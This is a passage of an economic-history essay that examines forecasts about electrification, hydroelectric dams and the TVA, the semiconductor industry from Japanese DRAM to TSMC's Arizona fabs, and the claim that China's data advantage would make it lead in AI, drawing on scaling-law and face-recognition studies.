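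One weakness of the forty-year figure is that it counts from the opening of Edison's station, which supplied direct current, mainly for lamps. The alternating-current motor that suited factories dates from 1888, and Niagara's large station from 1895. Counting from either date shortens the delay by several years or more.

Norway also electrified its factories much faster than the United States. The table compares American figures from Devine and David with Norwegian figures cited by Leknes and Modalsli.

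| Year | United States: electric motors as a share of the capacity driving factory machinery | Norway: electricity as a share of energy used in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | – | 1.2% |
| 1899 | under 5% | – |
| 1905 | – | 5.8% |
| 1910 | – | 44.6% |
| 1920 | just over 50% | 79.8% |
| 1929 | 78% | – |

The measures differ, and the Norwegian one probably includes electric furnaces, which raise the figure even if no workshop is redesigned. But Norway had little old industry to replace and plenty of cheap power, and its manufacturing went from using almost no electricity to running mostly on it in about fifteen years. That supports David's point about sunk costs. It also suggests that the forty-year delay in the United States was not inherent in the technology.

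Critics also doubt how much of the 1920s surge came from electricity. Industries that installed many motors may have improved quickly for other reasons, such as assembly lines or better management. In later work with Gavin Wright, David gave more weight to the jump in wages that encouraged employers to reorganise after the First World War and then new laws cut immigration. On this account, electrification was one cause among several, and the timing of the surge depended partly on events that nobody could have predicted from the technology.

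David wrote partly to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. His comparison of computers with electrification has held up less well than his history of factories. Crafts found that computing and communications equipment was already adding 0.68 percentage points to annual growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

### Dams, the Tennessee Valley and growth that lasted

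Factories that used a lot of power could still transform the places they moved to. To measure this, Severnini compared American counties that had a large dam (at least 100 megawatts) with counties where engineers had identified hydropower potential but nobody had developed it. For each dam county, he built a "synthetic" county, a weighted average of undeveloped counties that matched the dam county's population trend before the dam.

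Counties with dams built before 1950 had about 51% more people per square mile than comparison counties after 30 years, and 139% more after 60. Severnini detected no gain in counties with dams built after 1950. The published version, *The Power of Hydroelectric Dams* (Severnini, 2023), also finds that density more than doubled after 50 years in counties with pre-1950 dams, and reports modest effects for later dams.

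The difference fits the history of power prices. After 1950 new transmission lines carried electricity much further, and steam power stations became almost as cheap as hydroelectric ones. The price gap in the older dam counties had fallen from 45% in 1947 to about 10% by 2000, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet these counties continued to pull ahead of their twins, and Severnini attributes around half of their long-run growth to agglomeration benefits. He expresses the idea in terms of a firm's profit:

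- a small fall in the price of electricity raises profit in proportion to the electricity the firm uses;
- a rise in local population raises profit if the gain from having more firms and workers nearby exceeds the rise in wages and rents.

Cheap power attracts heavy users of electricity through the first effect. If the second effect is strong enough, other firms keep coming after the power advantage is gone. Vancouver, Washington, had an Alcoa smelter, a shipyard and a paper mill in the 1940s and now depends mainly on high technology and services.

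The evidence is weakest on whether the dams caused the growth. Severnini argues that politics often decided where the government built them, which helps his case because it means officials were not simply choosing places about to boom. But his example of a county that flourished is Blount County, Tennessee, after the Calderwood Dam. Alcoa built that dam to supply a smelter it had already opened there, so some of the county's growth came from the company's earlier decision. In other counties, wartime contracts arrived at about the same time as the power.

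Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied what happened when a subsidy ended. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest parts of the United States with dams, roads, a navigation canal and cheap electricity. Federal support peaked in the early 1950s at about 10% of a typical household's income, and a 1959 law made the power system pay for itself. Kline and Moretti compared the region with the rest of the country, the rest of the South, and areas where Congress considered similar authorities but never approved them.

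From 1940 to 1960, employment in both farming and manufacturing grew about 10–12 percentage points per decade faster than in the comparison areas. From 1960 to 2000, farming lost those gains, but manufacturing employment kept growing about 3 points per decade faster, even though the subsidies had ended. Manufacturing wages barely changed, but family incomes appear to have risen as people left farms for better-paid factory jobs.

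Cheap power may not have caused most of the TVA region's growth. Kline and Moretti cite work by Carl Kitchens, who found that most customers in TVA areas paid about the same for electricity as people elsewhere. Large manufacturers did pay less, but their contracts had only a limited effect on what factories produced. The roads and the canal could explain much of the growth. The TVA case shows that manufacturing outlasted the subsidy. Unlike Severnini's cases, it does not show that manufacturing outlasted cheap power, because the TVA's dams kept generating after 1960.

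Kline and Moretti do not expect the gains to be permanent. In their model, a county's manufacturing productivity depends on its natural advantages, on public works, and on how densely factories clustered there ten years earlier. A large enough push could bring a poor region lasting prosperity if clustering worked only above some threshold, but they found no sign of one. A given percentage increase in density raised productivity by the same percentage everywhere, so the lead should shrink slowly as the original investment wears out.

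The Tennessee Valley Authority raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%, enough to justify its cost, but Kline and Moretti attribute all of that gain to the public works themselves and none to the new cluster of industry. When a factory moved to Tennessee, the clustering benefits there were offset by equal losses in the place it left.

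## Memory chips, microprocessors and contract chipmaking, 1970 to 2026

In the 1980s many American experts expected Japan to dominate the world's semiconductor industry, because Japanese firms had become the best and largest makers of memory chips. The experts were right about memory for about ten years. But American firms then regained the largest share of the industry by selling microprocessors, and Korean firms overtook the Japanese in memory. Most of the world's advanced chips now come from Taiwan, whose leading chipmaker was founded in 1987.

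The technical advantage behind the forecast was manufacturing experience. Rivals can acquire such experience much more easily than they can acquire a coalfield, because engineers change jobs, firms license their designs, and factory equipment makers sell to competing firms.

### The learning curve

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into chips. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a chip, and the share of chips that work is called the yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90% of chips may fail when a firm starts making a new type, while under 10% may fail once it has experience. Processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the yield, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

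Economists describe this pattern with a learning curve, which relates unit cost to cumulative output, meaning everything the producer has made so far:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and a chip that costs $10 when a firm has made a million of them will cost $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and about $1.07 after a billion, which is about ten doublings.

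A rival that has made half as many chips has 25% higher costs per chip, so it loses money at a price that only just covers the leader's costs. The leader also has a reason to sell below its current cost for a while, because the extra volume will make later chips cheaper. On this reasoning, a small early lead should grow until the leader has most of the market.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improved along the learning curve because engineers deliberately worked on them, not simply because the factory had made more chips.

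### How Japan took the memory market

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of a computer. The first generation, the 1K chip, held about a thousand bits, and each later generation usually held four times as many as the one before. One maker's chips could replace another's, so buyers cared mostly about price and reliability. In 1972 Intel's 1K chip was the best-selling integrated circuit in the world and brought in over 90% of the company's revenue.

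The table takes market shares from *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) and dates and makers from *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008). Each share is the highest that a country's firms reached in that generation. The shares leave out IBM and AT&T, which made large numbers of memory chips for their own machines.

| DRAM generation | First commercial production | First maker | American share | Japanese share |
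|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1971 | Intel | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1975 | Texas Instruments | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1977 | Mostek (American) | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1980 | Hitachi | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1983 | Fujitsu | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1986 | Toshiba | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | Hitachi | 2% | 98% |

Anyone who relied on the learning curve in 1975 would have predicted that American firms would keep their lead in memory chips, since they had nearly all the experience. Langlois and Steinmueller explain how they lost it. A recession delayed American investment in the 16K chip, and the three leading producers had manufacturing problems, so Japanese firms had 42% of that market by the middle of 1979. For the 64K chip, the Japanese chose a cautious design that they could make by scaling up an existing process, while the Americans chose radical new designs and new processes, and several struggled to make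 the chips work.

Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics companies, which could pay for new factories during a recession. Most American chipmakers were small and independent. They cut investment in each downturn and then ran short of capacity in the recovery.

Japan also had some luck. In the early 1970s nearly half of its integrated circuits went into desktop calculators, which led its firms to develop CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power. American firms preferred a rival type, NMOS, which was cheaper at first. By 1983–84 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of the American firms' experience was obsolete.

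When memory prices collapsed and the American industry fell into recession in 1985, most American firms that sold DRAM on the open market stopped making it. Only Texas Instruments, which made its chips in Japan, and Micron, which made them in Idaho, continued.

### Why experts expected Japan to lead the whole industry

People who feared for the American industry reasoned that whoever sold the most memory would be the first to lower its costs through experience, because firms made memory in larger volumes than other chips. They also considered memory a "technology driver", meaning that the skills a firm gained from making it would lower the cost of the next generation of memory and of all its other chips. They concluded that Japan would come to lead in every kind of chip, and then perhaps in computers and other electronics.

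In 1983 the American chipmakers' trade association described DRAM as the product that allowed firms to cut costs in virtually all their other lines. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called the American industry "too fragmented" to compete with Japan's and recommended that firms consolidate. According to Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, the dominant view was that the United States had to imitate Japan closely.

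The evidence for this view looked strong at the time. The defect rate of Japanese chips was probably between a tenth and a half of the American rate. In 1986 Japanese yields averaged 75% and American yields 60%, so a working chip cost an American firm about 25% more if the wafers cost the same. America's share of the world semiconductor market fell from almost 62% in 1980 to 37% in 1989, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, which summarises a study by Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges. By then Japan had overtaken America.

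### What the forecast missed

Japan's lead in memory did not spread to other chips. By 1997 American firms again had more than half of the world market, and Japan's share had fallen to 29%.

Products other than memory could also drive manufacturing technology. American firms feared that without DRAM they would fall behind in CMOS, but they learned to make good CMOS circuits by producing logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and some specialised memory. As sales of personal computers grew, firms made microprocessors in large enough numbers to learn from them too. Microprocessors usually needed more layers of wiring than memory, so making them gave American firms and their equipment suppliers practice at wiring, which became increasingly important.

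The forecast also assumed that demand would change little. Between 1989 and 1996, computers' share of the integrated circuit market rose from 40% to 50%, while the share of consumer electronics and cars, where Japan was strongest, fell from 28% to 23%. In 1996 American companies made 72% of the world's microcomponents (microprocessors and related chips), including 43% made by Intel, and Japanese companies made 21%. Intel had ended the agreements that let other firms use its microprocessor patents, and it brought out new models faster. By 1998 it had more revenue than the next three chipmakers combined.

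Microprocessors sold on their design, so their makers could earn high margins even without the best factories. DRAM makers sold nearly identical products, so they had little protection when the industry had too many factories. Langlois and Steinmueller's figures imply that world DRAM sales fell from about $41 billion in 1995 to $25 billion in 1996. Japan had led in DRAM, where profits were hard to sustain.

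Japan did not keep its lead in memory either. Korean conglomerates could also pay for large factories with money from their other businesses, and Samsung was the largest maker of DRAM by the mid-1990s. The Korean government had made semiconductors a priority in its plan for 1977–81, when Korea's income per head was similar to Guatemala's. Korean firms obtained much of the technology from American companies. Three Korean firms made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985.

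Japanese chipmakers also lost their lead in DRAM despite having the best technology. Chuma and Hashimoto found that Japanese firms and IBM dominated the DRAM papers at the two main engineering conferences in the 1980s and 1990s. Samsung presented few until the mid-1990s, and Micron almost none. Yet Samsung was the first to sell 128M and 256M chips, and Micron concentrated on making its chips smaller. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its 16M chip to 71% of its 1991 area. Micron's newest version took up 28% of that 1991 area, so Micron could fit about two and a half times as many on a wafer. Japan's share of DRAM fell from over 70% around 1990 to about 10% in the mid-2000s. By the end of 2002 only one Japanese company, Elpida, still made ordinary DRAM, and Micron bought it in 2013 after it went bankrupt.

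### How far experience spreads

If each firm learned only from its own production, Japan's lead in volume would have been very hard to overcome. Irwin and Klenow tested this with quarterly sales data on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, from 1974 to 1992. Firms do not publish what each type of chip costs them, so Irwin and Klenow worked it out from prices and market shares, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more:

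cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 is an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price, and "cost" here already allows for the future savings that come from experience. They then estimated how much a firm's costs fell with its own output and with the output of others. On average, a chip made by another firm was worth about 0.3 of a chip made by the firm itself, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad:

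experience = own cumulative output + 0.3 × everyone else's cumulative output

Suppose the world has made 100 million chips of one type, 20 million of them by the leading firm and 10 million by a rival. If a chip made by another firm adds 0.3 times as much experience as a firm's own, the leader's experience is 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 million chips, and the rival's is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million. At a learning rate of 20%, the average that Irwin and Klenow found, the leader's costs are only about 5% lower than the rival's. They would be 20% lower if firms learned nothing from each other.

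Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, and that experience seldom carried over from one generation to the next. Experience with 4K chips helped firms make 16K chips, and experience with 256K chips helped with 1M chips, but Irwin and Klenow found no meaningful benefit in the other five cases. That fits the 64K generation, when seven new firms entered the market and five left. A country that led in one generation therefore had to win the lead in the next largely from scratch.

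These estimates depend on some strong assumptions. A firm that gained market share because its parent company tolerated losses would wrongly appear to have low costs. Experience is also hard to separate from the passage of time, because both increase together. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, their estimated learning rate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19% to 32%. They tested whether making memory chips helped firms make more memory chips, not whether it helped them make microprocessors.

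Studies of other chips differ on whether experience carries over. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, and found widespread learning from one generation to the next. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used orders from 2004 to 2019 to study factories that make logic chips for other companies, and estimated a learning rate of about 22%. They also estimated that a chip made with one process gives a firm about 18% as much experience with each of its other processes as with that process, and that a chip made abroad with the same process gives it about 14% as much.

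So the idea of a technology driver was partly true, at least for some kinds of chip. But memory was not the only product that could serve as one, and the studies agree that learning crosses borders. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this depends on whether firms are willing to share what they know. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China has made less progress than its neighbours despite similar policies.

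### Trade agreements, Sematech and quality control

Some people credit the American recovery to government policy. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement under which the Japanese government encouraged its firms to make fewer chips. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement had about the same effect as raising Japanese firms' costs by 25% for the 64K and 256K generations, and by 6% for the 1M chip.

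But most American firms had already stopped making DRAM, and few came back. The American share of the 4M chip, which came out three years after the agreement, was only 2%. Higher memory prices probably helped Micron, Texas Instruments and the Korean newcomers, so the agreement may explain Samsung's rise better than Intel's. The agreement also pressed Japan to buy more foreign chips, which could have helped American makers of logic chips, but Irwin and Klenow did not try to measure that effect.

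In 1987 American chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by the government. Langlois, in *Computers and Semiconductors*, concludes that cooperative research programmes never proved effective in either country, except in strengthening the companies that make factory equipment. That exception could be important because Pillai (2013) finds that progress in microprocessors has come largely from equipment makers, whose new machines let firms such as Intel make smaller transistors. But equipment makers also sell to foreign chipmakers, so a national programme that improves their machines gives its own country only a limited advantage.

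There is more evidence for better quality control. American firms spent much more on it in the late 1980s and copied Japanese methods, and Intel reportedly cut its defect rate to a tenth of its earlier level. American yields rose to 84% by 1991, but Japanese yields rose to 93%. By the same calculation as before, a working chip still cost an American firm about 11% more to make. That would have been a serious handicap in memory, where everyone charged the same price, but it mattered much less for a microprocessor with a high margin and few competitors.

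Without these improvements, American firms might have been unable to make good microprocessors, but the improvements alone would not have given them the market. The growth of the personal computer helped them more, and nobody planned it as a response to Japan. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that luck mattered at least as much as strategy. American firms happened to be good at designing logic chips, and demand shifted towards those chips.

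### How Taiwan built TSMC

Until the 1980s most large chip companies designed, made and sold their own chips. Then chip design software improved and manufacturing methods became more standard, which made it practical for one company to design a chip and another to make it. American memory makers struggled in the mid-1980s, but more semiconductor companies started up in America then than at any time before, and most of them specialised in design.

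These new companies needed somewhere to make their chips. Taiwan had neither strong technology nor large companies that could afford to develop it, so its government took on the early risk. In the mid-1970s it set up a laboratory and built a pilot factory in cooperation with the American company RCA. The laboratory moved into design and more advanced manufacturing, then passed its technology to private firms through licences and new companies. The government also provided an industrial park, cheap loans and tax breaks.

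One of the new companies was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which opened in 1987. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments. The Dutch company Philips supplied money and technology. TSMC was a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It sold no chips of its own, so customers could show it their designs without helping a competitor.

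A foundry can combine many customers' orders to keep an expensive factory busy, and chips are so light and valuable that shipping them costs very little. In the survey that Goldberg and colleagues used, factories in Taiwan made 56% of the wafers that design companies ordered between 2004 and 2019, and American factories made 7%. Production subsidies do not seem to explain Taiwan's lead. After adjusting for wages, quality and experience, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that costs in each of the other places they studied were 4–7% lower than in Taiwan. They interpret the difference as subsidy, although it could reflect other factors that their model omits.

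Their survey also shows why yields are a poor guide to who has the best technology. Between 2005 and 2008, all the Chinese orders had yields above 75%, compared with 89% of the Taiwanese orders. China was making older, easier types of chip, while Taiwan was making the newest.

Teece's warning about designing products for others to make did not come true for American chip designers, in large part because of TSMC. Few of them could afford a factory, but any of them could buy manufacturing from TSMC. TSMC also competed for their orders with Samsung and a few other foundries, which for many years limited how much of the profit it could take.

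### Why Intel fell behind

In the early 2010s, Intel had the best manufacturing technology in the world, a near monopoly in processors for personal computers and servers, and enough money to build any factory it needed. It lost its technical lead in the second half of that decade.

Chipmakers name manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes, though the numbers no longer match any length on the chip. Intel planned to sell chips from its 10 nm process in 2016, but too few of the chips worked, and volume production slipped to 2019. TSMC began volume production on its roughly comparable 7 nm process in 2018. In 2020 Intel announced that its next process was also late, by about a year, and it has since paid TSMC to make some of its processors.

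The immediate cause was an overambitious design. Intel tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step, a bigger increase than usual, while also changing some of the materials. It had to print the finest patterns in several passes, and each pass added a chance of error. TSMC took a smaller step and got it working. American memory makers had made a similar mistake with the 64K chip, when Japanese firms beat them with a more cautious design.

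Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light can print fine chip patterns in fewer passes than older machines. In 2012 Intel agreed to invest about $4 billion in ASML, the Dutch company developing them, and TSMC and Samsung invested too. TSMC was using the machines in volume by 2019, but Intel did not until 2023. Helping to fund the machines gave Intel little advantage because ASML also sold them to Intel's competitors.

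Smartphones are probably the deeper reason that TSMC caught up. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said that Intel turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone because Apple offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost. The cost estimate was wrong, and Apple sold far more phones than anyone had expected. Foundries got the orders instead, and from 2014 TSMC made most of Apple's processors. As the learning curve would predict, TSMC improved by making products for hundreds of customers, while Intel's factories made little except Intel's own chips.

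Intel's competitors also had more freedom to switch factories. Its main rival, AMD, spun off its factories in 2009. When those factories stopped developing the newest processes in 2018, AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC, while Intel's designers had to wait for Intel's own engineers to get new processes ready.

Volume alone does not explain when Intel lost its lead, because the company was still making processors in enormous numbers when its 10 nm process failed. With a less ambitious plan, it might have stayed ahead for several more years. Its market position lasted longer than its technical lead. Software for personal computers and servers ran on Intel's type of processor, and its revenue kept growing until 2021.

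### Chips made in Arizona

The United States has used grants, tax credits and the threat of tariffs to persuade TSMC to build fabs near Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC's planned spending there has risen from about $40 billion for two fabs in December 2022 to $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, and puts the number of planned fabs and packaging plants at twelve.

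Most of this was still only planned in December 2026. The table is based on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Fab | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
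| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By 2030 |
| Fourth | Not stated | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | Not stated | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date |

TSMC's first Arizona fab is a success. It contributes to the company's profits, and Apple expects it to supply more than 100 million chips in 2026. But the Arizona site's share of TSMC's output is small. TSMC expects the site to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, and the whole company can process roughly 1.4 million. Even 50,000 a month would be under 4% of that capacity, though it would be a larger share of TSMC's advanced chips.

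If only the newest process counts as leading-edge, none of TSMC's leading-edge production had moved to the United States by December 2026, because its 2 nm chips came from Taiwan. AMD (2026) already sells server processors made with that process and plans to make some of them in Arizona, but it has not announced a date. Intel, which lost the lead in chipmaking, has been using its own most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona since late 2025, and so far this is the only leading-edge production in the United States.

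The Arizona fabs also lag behind those in Taiwan because TSMC develops each process in Taiwan first. It began making 3 nm chips there at the end of 2022 and originally planned to make them in Arizona in 2026, but has since moved that target to the second half of 2027. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that some of what engineers learn applies only to the factory where they developed the process. They have to repeat that learning at a new factory, which is partly why moving a process is slow. Arizona also lacks the advanced packaging plants that TSMC uses to join processors to memory, and early construction work on the first one started only in 2026.

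## The claim that the country with the most data would lead, 2017 to 2026

Around 2018 many people expected China to lead in AI because it had the most data. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people paid, ordered meals and hired bicycles through smartphone apps that recorded what they did. The forecast was fairly accurate for face recognition, where Chinese firms could train on video from police cameras, but poor for language models, which learned mostly from public web pages that a lab in any country could copy. By 2026 Chinese officials considered a shortage of good training data one of their country's weaknesses.

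### The argument at its strongest

The best-known advocate was Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had trained as an AI scientist and once ran Google's business in China. In a 2017 paper, he and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that a very good scientist with plenty of data would beat a brilliant one with little, and that this would help decide which countries led in AI. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), they reported that people in China paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, ordered food by phone 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. They called the resulting advantage "insurmountable by other countries".

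In his 2018 book, *AI Superpowers*, Lee answered the objection that most of the best researchers worked in America. He argued, according to Fortune (2018), that AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery", which rewarded brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers would be enough and access to data would matter most. Lee also expected the advantage to reinforce itself. His slides, hosted by NYU (2020), show a loop in which more data makes a better product, which attracts more users and revenue, which pay for more scientists and machines. One slide reads "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI".

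China's rules seemed to help too. Lee and Triolo thought its officials would put fewer obstacles in the way of new technology. CBBC, a business group that promotes trade between Britain and China, reported Lee's view that Chinese companies and the state could easily collect data that was hard to get in the West. In September 2018, Lee told a conference that if data was the oil of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported that he also predicted China would be level with the United States in AI technology within five years, which would be by September 2023.

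### What doubling the data buys

Lee was right that AI improves with data. A machine-learning model adjusts itself to fit examples, and with more examples it usually makes fewer mistakes on new cases. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how many fewer. They worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They trained models on larger and larger random samples of the same data, roughly doubling the sample each time and looking for the best size of model at each step. In every task they tried, error followed a power law, the same type of formula as the learning curve for chips:

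error = a × (amount of data)^(−β)

Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by a fixed percentage. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the estimates of β.

| Task | β | Fall in error per doubling | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
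| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times as much |

Suppose an image classifier trained on a million pictures gets 10% of new pictures wrong. With two million pictures it gets 8.1% wrong, with four million 6.5%, and with eight million 5.3%. The first extra million pictures removed 1.9 percentage points of error, and the last four million removed only 1.2.

Error in language models is measured by the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a β of 0.095 for the type of model that later became standard, so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. Text still matters, since small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability, partly because nobody could predict every word and some loss is unavoidable. But by these figures, having a few times more text than a rival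 is a modest advantage. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If that gave it four times as much data of the right kind, its models' error would be about 35% lower in classifying images, but their loss would be only 9–12% lower in predicting words.

A country with less data can make up the gap in other ways. Hestness and colleagues found that better methods reduced error at every amount of data, while adding data still brought the same proportional improvement. In one language test, switching to a different training algorithm cut the loss, a measure of error, by about 5%, as much as training on about 70% more data would have. More data also helps only with larger models and more computing. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a lab with ten times as much computing should use less than twice as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,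 raised that figure to about three times as much, which made data more important, though the amount needed still grew more slowly than computing.

### Text that anyone could copy

Hestness and colleagues measured the gain from adding more data of the same kind. Records of meals and bicycle rides can improve a meal-delivery service, but a model does not learn to write or program from them. Language models needed text, and most of the text they needed was on the open web.

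Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few others had approved. The collection was 96 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. Later models needed far more text, and many labs took it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of the web and gives them away. A lab in Beijing or Paris could download the same files as one in San Francisco. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Common Crawl had by then released 100 snapshots, more than enough to train recent language models.

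China's own web was also a poor source of data. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English nearly half, according to W3Techs figures cited in The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). The Chinese figure probably understates how much people write in the language, because much of that writing is inside apps. But WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share their data with outside developers, so most Chinese labs cannot use it.

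How labs chose their text mattered as well as how much they had. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares four public collections. The best one came entirely from Common Crawl with careful filtering, and it beat two that added sources such as Wikipedia. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares test models trained on equal amounts of text from two filtered collections. The collection that favoured educational pages gave better results on school-style exams, and the other did better on common-sense questions. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) corrupted training data by varying amounts and added a quality term to the scaling law. They found that with cleaner data a much smaller model, which needs less computing, can do as well.

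Filtering does not always help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same pool of 670 million tokens (words or parts of words). The larger models eventually did better with the whole pool than with any of five filtered versions of it. This supports Lee's view that more data is better, at least where text is scarce, but those models needed much more computing to benefit from the text that the filters removed. The pool was also very small, less than a five-thousandth of the size of one of the collections used for SmolLM2.

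Lee's forecast was for September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The leading language models were then American, and Chinese ones were still some months behind in 2026. Lee was right that China had an advantage in user data, but that turned out not to be the input that mattered most.

### The early critics

Jeffrey Ding, whose later argument about diffusion appears above, was an early sceptic. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he noted that people often cited data as a Chinese advantage, but that China's closed internet could help or hurt. It would give Chinese firms sole use of their data, which would help if data was scarce, but it would exclude China from the gains if other countries shared theirs. By 2019 Ding thought people were exaggerating China's strength in AI (Vanian 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and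 Artificial Intelligence*).

Jeffrey Ding put the main objection most clearly in a McKinsey Global Institute interview, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He said data is "always application-specific", so having the most phone users does not help a country build self-driving cars. He believed that Waymo, Google's sister company, had recently driven more miles in simulation than on real roads. He also doubted that Chinese people cared little about privacy, citing surveys in which a large majority opposed the sharing of facial data.

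Matt Sheehan went further in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) by splitting data into five dimensions and judging each one separately.

| Dimension | Who was ahead | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | Chinese firms grew faster at home, but Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide and WeChat 1.1 billion |
| Depth | China | Apps recorded more of what people did offline |
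| Quality | United States | Records were more accurate, and more of them were digital |
| Diversity | United States | Users of American services spoke more languages and came from more countries |
| Access | China | Firms could use video from public cameras |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. His closing point, which has held up best, was that if such methods spread, user data could become less valuable and chips and researchers more valuable.

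After ChatGPT appeared, the economist Stephen Roach (2023) added a political objection, arguing that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which put China's leaders in a dilemma. Censorship makes Chinese chatbots avoid questions about Xi Jinping, but it has not stopped Chinese labs from building strong models. It may matter less than Roach expected because much of what a model needs, such as mathematics and computer code, is not political.

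### Face recognition and recommendation

Face recognition suited Lee's argument because image tasks gain much more than language tasks do from each doubling of data, and a foreign lab cannot download police video from the web. Chinese companies dominated the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's accuracy rankings, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022).

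Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether government data had contributed. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on face recognition, about 1,100 of which had won government contracts. A firm that works for the police in a Chinese city gets access to video from its street cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore called a police contract data-rich if the area had more new cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They counted each firm's software products before and after its first contract. Comparing the two kinds of contract let them separate the effect of the data from benefits that both kinds bring, such as money and political connections.

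Over three years, a data-rich contract led a firm to release about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce contract did, a gain of 20% over its earlier output. It also led to 2.9 more government products, a gain of 52%. A firm could use the same video, or an algorithm trained on it, to serve both the police and shops that wanted to track customers.

The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products after winning them, so the extra cameras explain only about a quarter of the rise that followed a data-rich contract. Data may have contributed more than that, because data-scarce contracts came with some video too. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese firms with one another and counted products instead of measuring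 accuracy, so their results are good evidence that data helped these firms but much weaker evidence that it put China ahead of other countries. The Chinese state was also an eager customer, while some American cities banned the technology.

Recommendation is another task where users produce the data the product needs, because what people watch helps predict what they will watch next. ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, became one of the world's most successful companies at it. But TikTok's data on American tastes came from American users. The advantage went to whichever company had the users, and a Chinese company could get them only by competing abroad, as Facebook had done. Companies also keep their recommendation systems private, so nobody can rank them the way the American standards agency ranks face recognition systems.

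### Expert data and data that models make

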